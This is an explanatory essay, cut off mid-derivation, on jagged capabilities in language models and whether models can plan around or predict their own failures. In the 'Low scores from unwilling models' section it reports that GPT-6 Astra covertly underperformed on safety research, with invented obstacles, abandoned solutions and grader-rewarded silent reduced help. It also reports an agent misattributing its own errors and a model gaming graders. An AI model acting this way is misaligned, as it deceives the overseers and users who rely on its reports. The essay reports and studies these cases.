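# Jagged capabilities in language models, and whether they stop a model from planning around its own weaknesses

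## What jagged capabilities are, and the argument about planning around them

Large language models are far better at some tasks than at others that look no harder to a person. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. By spring 2026, the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, read 50.6% of the clocks correctly, while people read 90.1% correctly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, puts the two results side by side. The comparison describes the field at that time rather than any single model, since the results come from different systems. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*,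 names OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High as the best clock reader.

Models' strengths and weaknesses both change quickly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounted in October 2026 how OpenAI, five years earlier, had celebrated a model that scored 55% on a grade-school exam on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By the time of that article, another OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, reported in April that many of the failures identified in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. New ones appear, however, and Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, wrote in September that models still make basic blunders. Any list of weaknesses goes out of date within months. A more lasting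 question is whether a model can arrange its work so that its current weaknesses matter less, or whether the unevenness undermines that ability too.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level at checkers and intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection had refined seeing and moving for so long that people do both without effort and don't notice how hard they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because humans are bad at it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph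 until the 2010s.

Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox, that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict what will be easy or hard for AI. He seems right about prediction. Comparing two decimals is a skill that humans developed recently and learn at school, so by Moravec's explanation it should be easy for machines, but leading chatbots were getting it wrong in 2024. Jaggedness is the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, without specifying whether the task will be easier or harder for them.

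The word "jagged" comes from an experiment on management consultants. A team from Harvard, Wharton, MIT and other institutions posted *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal version followed in 2026 (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues). The team recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's individual contributors, and had each do a baseline task without AI. They then randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model in spring 2023), or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to prompt it.

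Half the consultants (385) worked on 18 tasks about inventing and launching a new shoe, which the researchers had pretested to check that they were within GPT-4's abilities. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 32% better on average. (The working paper gave 40%, as does co-author Ethan Mollick's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*.) The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, with a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting overview. The consultants with AI also finished sooner, and graders who did not know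 the correct answer rated their recommendations, including the wrong ones, as more coherent.

That second half of the experiment used only one task, picked because the model failed at it, so it can't show how common such tasks are. It does show how hard it is, even for specialists doing familiar work, to tell which tasks a model can do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what a model can and can't do the "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that seem equally difficult to a knowledge worker may fall on either side of it.

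"Jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase in a social media post. According to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Karpathy's post shifted the idea from AI's effects on its users to the abilities of the models themselves. In *Jagged Intelligence*, he described models that solved complex mathematical problems yet called 9.11 larger than 9.9, played senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, miscounted the letter "r" in "barrier", and could not tell whether two circles overlapped. He wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving skills, by contrast, are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood.

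People's abilities are uneven too, so a definition of jaggedness has to allow for that. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines jaggedness as departure from the typical human profile and summarizes it in a single index. A model with the same peaks and valleys as people therefore counts as smooth, and so does one that beats people by an equal margin at everything.

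### Models, agents, harnesses and plans

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (The Yale Review, 2026), describes how it is trained. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After many repetitions, developers train the network further on conversation, following instructions and writing code. Part of that later training uses verifiable rewards, which are signals from an automatic check, such as a passed test or a correct final answer.

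The 15 puzzle is a small example of how predicting the next word can amount to solving a problem. A player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solved game as a sentence. The first 16 symbols give the starting position, each later symbol names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. For a model trained on these sentences, predicting the next symbol means choosing the next move.

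Planning here means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their results before acting. A network trained on enough solved puzzles might instead choose a good move by recognizing patterns on the board, without predicting where the move leads, and someone who saw only the moves could not easily tell whether it had planned. Planning includes ordering the steps of a given task and, at a higher level, deciding which goal, approach or experiment to pursue, which is called high-level planning. A workaround, which is a way of reaching a goal without using a weak ability, usually requires high-level planning because it changes the approach while keeping the goal.

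An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools and seeing the results of its actions. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and decides what it can remember. Harnesses make a large difference to what people see. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's 2026 remark that the free voice mode of ChatGPT would "fumble the dumbest questions" while Codex, OpenAI's paid coding agent, could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

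Some apparent weaknesses of a model are gaps in its harness. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and was told that the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. This accounts for the lack of a correct answer but not for the invented one, since a model without a timer could have said that it couldn't time the run.

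### The argument that jaggedness blocks its own remedy

The timer is a small instance of a general worry, which runs as follows.

1. To plan around a weakness, a system must know that it has the weakness, have another route to the goal, and choose that route in time.
2. These are abilities as well, so they may be among the things that a jagged system does badly.
3. If they are, the system's strengths elsewhere may go unused, because nothing directs the work towards them.

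Suppose an agent has to record the time shown on a clock in a photograph, but reads such clocks correctly about half the time. It might still be able to get the right time by writing a program to measure the angles of the hands, looking up when the camera took the picture, or asking someone. But if it treats its first reading as reliable, it won't do any of these, however well it can program.

The consultants of 2023 were in much the same position. They could have done the analysis themselves, as their colleagues without AI did, who solved the case 84.5% of the time. But they didn't know that this was a case where they should. Karpathy's 2024 post named models' lack of "cognitive self-knowledge" as the big problem behind jaggedness, though he thought better training could fix it. Mitchell wrote two years later that AI systems still lack a sense of when to be confident. Both claims are judgements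 by well-placed observers, not measurements.

A question about a car wash provides more direct evidence that a system can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it in time. The question, which began as a post on the social network Mastodon according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. R&D World reports that 42 of 53 models said to walk in a test from early 2026. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 questions on the same pattern, each with an impossible premise buried under numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to proceed on 54.8% of them. Some answers are especially relevant here because they pointed out the obstacle and then supplied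 the plan anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44.0% of the questions and avoided the trap on only 27.1%. GPT-5.5 did it on 21.7% and avoided the trap on 45.5%.

When the researchers removed the misleading framing and asked about the underlying fact, models that had failed could often state it. Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model had already failed, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday use. But whatever the exact rates, a model can be able to state an obstacle and still fail to act on it, which is why the first premise includes the words "in time".

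The second premise is only that these abilities may be weak, and how likely that is depends on how separate a model's skills are. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of general reasoning, told Metz that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence. If he is right, a model's brilliance at mathematics is no reason to expect it to judge well when to stop relying on its own eyesight. The car-wash results are partial evidence against this view. Across the 12 models, resistance to the traps correlated closely with general reasoning ability, which suggests that at least this form of judgement improves along with other skills.

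Morris and colleagues come closest to holding the conclusion. They suggest that a highly jagged system may be a specialist without the breadth to carry out complex plans across several domains on its own, and so would keep needing people to make up for its weaknesses. They add that such a system would arguably pose less risk of escaping human control than a smooth one. Their reasoning, which is shorter than the three premises, is that a plan that crosses domains is likely to require something the system does badly. They do not explain why the system could not plan around that weakness. They present the idea as a possibility and call for empirical research on how jaggedness relates to real-world risk. They also raise an opposite possibility, that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its relative deficits.

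They also propose that software interfaces could give agents a profile of what different models and tools do well, to help them select the right one. This further complicates the first premise, because an agent with such a profile would not need to discover its own weaknesses. Whether the argument applies can therefore depend on the harness as much as on the model.

### The reply from trial and error

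The reply to this argument is that a system can also get past a weakness by trying something, seeing that it failed, and trying something different. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty function and runs the tests gets an error message. The agent doesn't need to know beforehand that it is bad at that kind of function, or make the right choice before starting. It also doesn't need a second approach in reserve, because it can come up with one after the first fails. "In time" then means before the damage becomes permanent or the budget runs out, which is a far looser deadline.

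Of the people named here, Karpathy comes closest to holding this view, though he also named the problem. In a December 2025 passage from *2025 LLM Year in Review*, quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that training on verifiable rewards leads models to break problems into intermediate steps and develop strategies "for going back and forth to figure things out". No one has to program these strategies in. He was describing what training produces, not answering the argument above, and he did not claim that such strategies could replace self-knowledge and foresight. The essay also implies a limit, because he expects abilities to spike near domains where answers can be checked. The economist Joshua Gans similarly told Metz that feedback showing what works is much easier to get in coding, which is not representative of everything AI does.

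Trial and error works only under certain conditions, the most obvious being that failure is visible. Reading the photographed clock doesn't meet that condition, because an agent that writes down the wrong time gets no error message and may carry the mistake into everything it does afterwards. A defender of the original argument can also press the second premise again, because recognising a failed attempt and producing a really different one are abilities too, and a jagged system may be bad at either. A defender of the reply can answer that these are easier than foresight, since the system already has the result of its attempt and no longer has to predict it.

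## How uneven current models are, and why

Comparing how jagged two models are requires a common scale for tasks as different as competition mathematics and visual puzzles. Morris and colleagues use the spread of human scores as that scale. They calculate their jaggedness index in three steps.

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score, then divide by the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how widely people differ. The result is a z-score. A z-score of 2 means that the model scored two human standard deviations above the human average.
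2. Clip the extremes. Any z-score above a chosen limit C counts as C, and any below −C counts as −C. Morris and colleagues suggest a limit of 3.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all the tasks.

In symbols, for a model that scores xᵢ on task i, where people average μᵢ with a standard deviation of σᵢ:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

J = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

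Here N is the number of tasks, z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores, and J is the index, which lies between 0 and C. Without clipping, one vastly superhuman skill could dominate the index, and a task that no person can do could make it infinite.

Morris and colleagues try the method on two Google models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the 2025 AIME, a 15-question American mathematics competition on which human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that involve inferring a visual rule from a few examples, it scored 41%. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores average 0.49, and the index is the distance of each from that average, about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75%, for z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index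 of 0.91. It improved on both tests, but more on the visual puzzles, where its predecessor had been weak.

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between two z-scores, so it can't show whether Gemini became smoother overall. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. If the second task had been reading clocks instead of solving visual puzzles, the newer model would have looked far more jagged. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro read 28.9% of the clocks in ClockBench correctly, while people read about 90%.

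The tests also limit how high a model can score. A perfect score corresponds to a z-score of only 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that got everything right would have an index of 0.47. A falling index may therefore mean only that a model's strengths exceed what a test can measure. For example, a model that can prove new theorems scores no higher on AIME than one that can just answer all 15 questions.

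The indices also depend on the choice of human baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from people good enough to enter the AIME, whereas the visual one is closer to the general population. If the mathematics baseline came from ordinary adults, they would probably do so badly on the AIME that both models would reach the limit of 3, and the indices would rise to 2.01 and 1.26.

Morris and colleagues discuss three ways of choosing the tasks. A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, has only ten to twenty entries but may miss skills that people lack. Practical skills, such as coding, are easier to interpret, but there are too many to test (one European catalogue has about 14,000). A list based on what people use models for would be the most relevant to policy but would need revising as the economy changed.

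On every task, the index compares an unaided model with unaided people, so a model that misreads clocks but could find a workaround gets the same score as one that couldn't. The index measures the weaknesses a system would have to work around, but not whether it can do so.

### The profile in 2026

Nobody has published a jaggedness index over a broad set of tasks for the newest models, so we have to judge how uneven they are from separate tests. At the start of 2026, models did best on academic questions. Stanford HAI reports a top score of 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Performance was weakest on physical work. Robots completed only 12% of real household tasks, although they succeeded 89.4% of the time at handling objects in simulation.

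In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's choices between anonymous answers, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks in ClockBench correctly. When models misread a clock, they were typically off by one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people. Errors that large suggest that the models confused the hands or misread the dial, rather than slightly misjudging an angle.

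Many gaps have narrowed quickly. The first ClockBench results, which appear in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, had a best model score of 13.3%, against 89.1% for a group of just five people. On programming, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) records how many of 30 app-development tasks each model completes. Some of the changes are:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result | People | Source |
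|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 55% (about 2021) | Solved easily (2023) | 60% (children aged 9 to 12) | Mint |
| ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 75% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 64.2% | Morris and colleagues |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | About 12% | 66.3% (early 2026) | About 72% | Stanford HAI |
| Reading analogue clocks | 13.3% (2025) | 50.6% (March 2026) | About 90% | The Decoder; Stanford HAI |
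| Android programming | 28.0% (17 September 2026) | 40.0% (later listing) | Not given | Android Developers |

Models have improved most in mathematics. In 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a problem open since the 1930s. The models took 88 hours, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026).

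It's hard to tell from the Android score whether models still have a large gap in a field where they are otherwise strong. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model listed, scored 40%, but Android Developers gives a margin of 24% to 56%. The model's runs also got 80.9% of the way to a complete solution on average, so many of the failures were near misses. And there is no human score to show whether the tasks are easy for people.

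A Google DeepMind test published on 24 November 2026 provides better evidence about easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple to explain, easy for people, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly at the first attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across a family.

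Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that fails 3% of questions at random will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). It is more telling that each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every family of questions, even in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the test. An agent can plan to avoid a kind of task that it always fails, but if it avoids one that it fails only now and then, it also gives up many successes. Checking the answer or trying again may then be more useful than a workaround.

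Some complaints from autumn 2026 concern judgement, for which there is no comparable score. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but having great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It often went beyond the task and seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. This is one commentator's reading of mostly negative user feedback. If it's right, the weakness would matter for high-level planning, because a plan for the wrong goal fails even when the model carries it out well.

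### Low scores from unwilling models

A model may also score badly because it is reluctant to do the task. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, had done worse work on some safety research without telling its users. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes the main experiment. Researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation in the code, so that the same task looked like either safety research or research into making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

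Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded them. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. The poor work is therefore closely linked to the doubts, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It also found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities.

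Astra's behaviour could easily be mistaken for bad planning. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account, in which the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the model couldn't solve a problem when it had in fact found a solution and dropped it. The matched tasks made it possible to tell the difference, but most capability tests have no such comparison.

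### Proposed causes

Many explanations of jaggedness start with verifiable rewards. When a program can check an answer, developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce whatever worked. Mathematics and coding suit this method well. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner contrasts them with business strategy, where it may take years to learn what worked, and with arranging a child's summer camps, which doesn't require great intellect but has no obvious score.

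The best statistical evidence is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares trends on four measures of progress. Three of them lean heavily on mathematics and programming, and progress on these sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them with more reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. The fourth measure, from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no change of pace.

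WeirdML also consists of programming tasks with automatic scores, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. If this is why progress did not speed up there, a checkable answer is not enough, and developers also have to train on similar tasks. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. None of the four measures focuses mainly on work without clear answers, where the verifiable-reward explanation predicts the slowest progress.

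It's also hard to separate the effect of rewards from the effect of data because, as The Korea Times points out, the fields that AI has changed most have vast amounts of training data, rapid feedback, and clear right and wrong answers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, emphasizes data. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most work there is plenty of text about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Code is an exception because the program is itself text.

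Clocks provide a small test of the data explanation. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) notes that clock photographs on the internet mostly show a few times of day, such as ten past ten. A model could memorize those pictures without learning how to read a dial. If that were the whole problem, more varied pictures should solve it. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar designs but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands, so they had learned something narrower than the general rule for reading a clock.

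Mitchell gives similar examples from text. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. In 2025, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to grade-school word problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now old, and such failures may be rarer today, but the results still show that a high score can depend on how closely the questions resemble the training data.

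Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a mathematical theory of uneven training. Each training step changes the model's parameters to reduce its error, and a given ability improves only as far as the same change also helps it. They approximate the gain in ability i at one step as −η⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩, where η is the step size, ∇Cᵢ is the direction in which the ability improves fastest, and g is the gradient of the training error. The angle brackets measure how well the two directions line up, and the minus sign appears because training moves against g to reduce the error. Abilities that line up with the training objective improve most, and the rest fall behind.

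Shu and Wei prove that a lasting concentration of this kind produces uneven abilities, but they assume that gains are roughly proportional to the training pressure an ability receives, which is already most of the conclusion. Their treatment of "coupling" is more useful. Training one ability also improves another if their directions agree, and harms it if they conflict. Whether practice at mathematics makes a model better at judging its own limits depends on coupling, which has to be measured. Models with stronger general reasoning fell into fewer traps on the car-wash questions, which is a small piece of evidence that some of the benefit carries over.

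A third explanation is encoding, the form in which text and images reach the model. Mitchell describes how a language model receives each word as a list of numbers, without the individual letters laid out. To count the r's in "strawberry", which Mint recalls as a famous failure of 2023, the model has to know how the word is spelled, while a person can read the letters off the page. In Bhatia's notation for the 15 puzzle, a tile and the one directly below it are four places apart in the text, so the model has to learn that they are neighbours.

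For images, the main evidence comes from Kelly and colleagues, who found that extra reasoning produced far smaller gains on visual questions than on text and symbols. This would be expected if the necessary detail never reached the reasoning in a usable form. In the clock experiment, models that confused the hour and minute hands also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty lies less in training data than in how models combine several visual cues. However, neither finding shows that the encoding is the cause, since poor visual training could produce the same errors.

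The last proposed cause is a lack of memory. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so what it learns on the job has to fit in its context window (the text it can take in at once) or in notes that the harness keeps. Toner gives the example of a colleague who manages a research centre's finances. The work depends on knowing which guidance is out of date, which of several awkward web portals to use, and whom to ask for an exception. Little of this is written down in a form that anyone could paste into a model.

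The evidence on memory is indirect, because most tests measure how well a model uses a long document it already has, rather than how well it would learn from one week to the next if it could keep what it learned. Context windows have grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, and some now hold several books. Stanford HAI reports that models handle simple lookups in long texts well but struggle to find several matching pieces of information or apply conditions throughout. They can do it if someone guides them to check the items one by one, but this is slow and expensive.

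### Which causes would weaken planning or self-knowledge

The limits of verifiable rewards probably matter most for high-level planning. An automatic check can train a model to order the steps that lead to a passed test. It is much less useful for training a model to judge whether the test was worth passing or whether another approach would have been better, because the results of those choices arrive late and depend on many other things. Self-knowledge should be easier to train, because developers can compare a model's estimate of its chances with what then happens and reward accurate estimates. If models are bad at estimating their chances, the likely reason is that training has not targeted this skill, and the weakness could shrink quickly once training does.

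Rewards can also make a model worse at reporting its own limits. According to IT之家, the gap between Astra's performance on safety tasks and on capabilities tasks grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders scored the model higher for reducing its help without saying so than for either openly refusing or making a full effort. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour, but a grader that scores this way would teach a model to hide the information that a user or another agent needs to plan around the model's weaknesses.

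Training data could distort a model's self-knowledge in another way. Most writing about what is easy and hard describes people, and any writing about language models in the training data describes earlier ones. A model that predicted its abilities from what people find easy would predict that it reads clocks well, and one that predicted them from descriptions of earlier models might predict that it fails at arithmetic.

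Encoding seems unlikely to weaken planning in general, but it could hide particular failures. If the details that distinguish two times on a clock never reach the model's reasoning, the model has no indication that it has made a mistake. Toner describes a related case from AI Village, a project that gives agents computers and a shared goal. Google's Gemini was selling merchandise online and wrote a blog post about technical faults it had encountered, including an unresponsive "publish" button. Almost all of these supposed faults were Gemini's own failure to click in the right place. Gemini detected that something had gone wrong but attributed it to the website, and working around a website fault doesn't correct inaccurate clicking.

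Missing memory would mainly keep a model from building up knowledge of its own weaknesses. A person who has misread several clocks learns to look twice, but an agent that starts each session afresh has to rediscover the problem each time unless its harness keeps a record. Missing memory wouldn't stop the agent from planning a short task well, and it's the easiest of the four causes for a developer to offset from outside the model.

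### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner expects AI to keep getting better and to keep failing in important ways. Part of her argument is that better training may not remove some differences between settings. For example, an enemy has every reason to trick a military AI system, whereas no one is trying to trick an AI that a scientist is using. Robots can already mix and test some kinds of material automatically, but other laboratory work depends on building a part, finding that it doesn't quite fit, and building another. Toner, who uses an adapted version of Mollick's diagram of the jagged frontier, argues that abilities will arrive at different times and that the order matters. She does not claim that any of this is beyond AI forever.

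Mitchell thinks the cause is more fundamental. Language models learn by predicting text, without a body, drives of their own, or the active search for information through which people and other animals learn. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, fixing one weakness does little to fix others. Mitchell's argument would be easier to test if she specified which tasks should stay hard for models, since many tasks once cited as hard no longer are.

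*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains how unevenness could survive even large improvements. It represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at some points, scattered at random, and estimates the answers in between. For a task x between two neighbouring known points a and b, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a). This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, so wide gaps produce the worst errors.

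A task is also more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Similarly, scaling a model up makes its errors smaller without changing their relative pattern.

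This result assumes that new knowledge arrives regardless of where the gaps are, but developers often target the gaps. Reed describes companies that build training environments for AI developers, where an engineer may spend a week fixing one observed failure. In Gans's bridge, a single extra support in the middle of the 8-metre span would reduce the experienced average to 3.6 metres, nearly as good as the 3.4 metres from doubling all the supports. Targeted work can therefore make a model's capabilities more even, but only where someone has noticed a gap. Gans also shows that a user who can see the long spans can benefit from an AI that would be too unreliable to use blindly, and an agent that could see its own long spans would have the same advantage.

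In the newsletter post *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, August 2026), Michael Dickens expects the gaps in AI's abilities to fill soon, without claiming to know which skills will come next. Dickens points out that five years earlier, AI was useless at most of what the best models now do well. It could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021, and it has written code autonomously only since 2025. Assuming that AI will improve at its present strengths but gain no new ones therefore means predicting a break with recent history. One reason Dickens expects rapid progress is that models are now so good at helping to develop better models.

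Much of this is compatible with Toner's view. Today's gaps can close while new ones open at a higher level, as happened when models went from failing at arithmetic to misreading clocks. The sharper disagreement is about whether automated AI research would close the remaining gaps all at once. Reed thinks it would not, because researchers who work only inside a data centre, whether human or artificial, can't tell if a new model is better at a task they have no good way to measure. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic grading of SWE-bench, a popular coding test.

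The mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026 support Dickens's view on speed, but they don't settle the disagreement with Reed, because proofs are among the easiest things to check. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is more relevant, though games also have clear results. Rapid gains in work that no program can grade, such as choosing a business strategy or running a laboratory, would be much stronger evidence that models can lose their jaggedness without someone finding and fixing each weakness.

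## Whether models can predict their own failures

Researchers test whether a model can predict where it is likely to fail by asking it to estimate its chance of success before it tries a task (its in-advance confidence). These estimates can go wrong in two ways, one much easier to correct than the other.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and its tasks are split evenly between the two. It estimates its chance of success at 90% for every easy task and 60% for every hard one. Its calibration, the agreement between its estimates and its actual success rates, is poor because it expects to complete 75% of its tasks but completes only 50%. But its discrimination is good because it gives every easy task a higher estimate than any hard one.

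Suppose that an agent earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, so a task is worth taking if the chance of success is above 50%. An agent that trusts its estimates accepts everything. It gains an average of 60 cents on each easy task, loses an average of 60 cents on each hard one, and earns nothing overall. If it accepted only tasks with an estimate above 75%, it would turn down the hard half and earn an average of 30 cents per task offered. The higher threshold compensates for the overestimates without making them more accurate. No threshold could help an agent that estimated 50% for every task, even though it would be perfectly calibrated.

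The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The agent in the example scores 0.80 rather than 1 because it sometimes fails at easy tasks and succeeds at hard ones.

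### Estimates, bets and progress reports

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The first used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt, warning it that wrongly predicting success could have very serious consequences, and separately had it attempt the task.

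Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. As the Claude models' general ability rose, their overconfidence shrank steadily, and they seemed to get better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models started from a low level on these task-by-task predictions, though, and were still worse at them than several Llama and GPT models.

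In the next experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. As in the example above, a correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context window, and Barkan and colleagues told the model that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. They drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. The 512 runs covered every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

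By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept about half the time, which was the ideal rate, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also came to earn much more. GPT 4.1 barely changed and still earned roughly nothing, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their discrimination rose only slightly. Their stated estimates fell much less than their acceptance rates, so in effect they had raised their threshold for accepting. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

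Either all the models could do each of these tasks or none could, so a model could have made perfect choices using only general information about what is hard for language models. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can identify weaknesses that other models don't share.

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the choices made sense given the estimates. For each level of accumulated profit w, they found the threshold p that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. A rational agent whose estimate is exactly at the threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility u, the value it places on a given profit, must satisfy

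p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

which rearranges to

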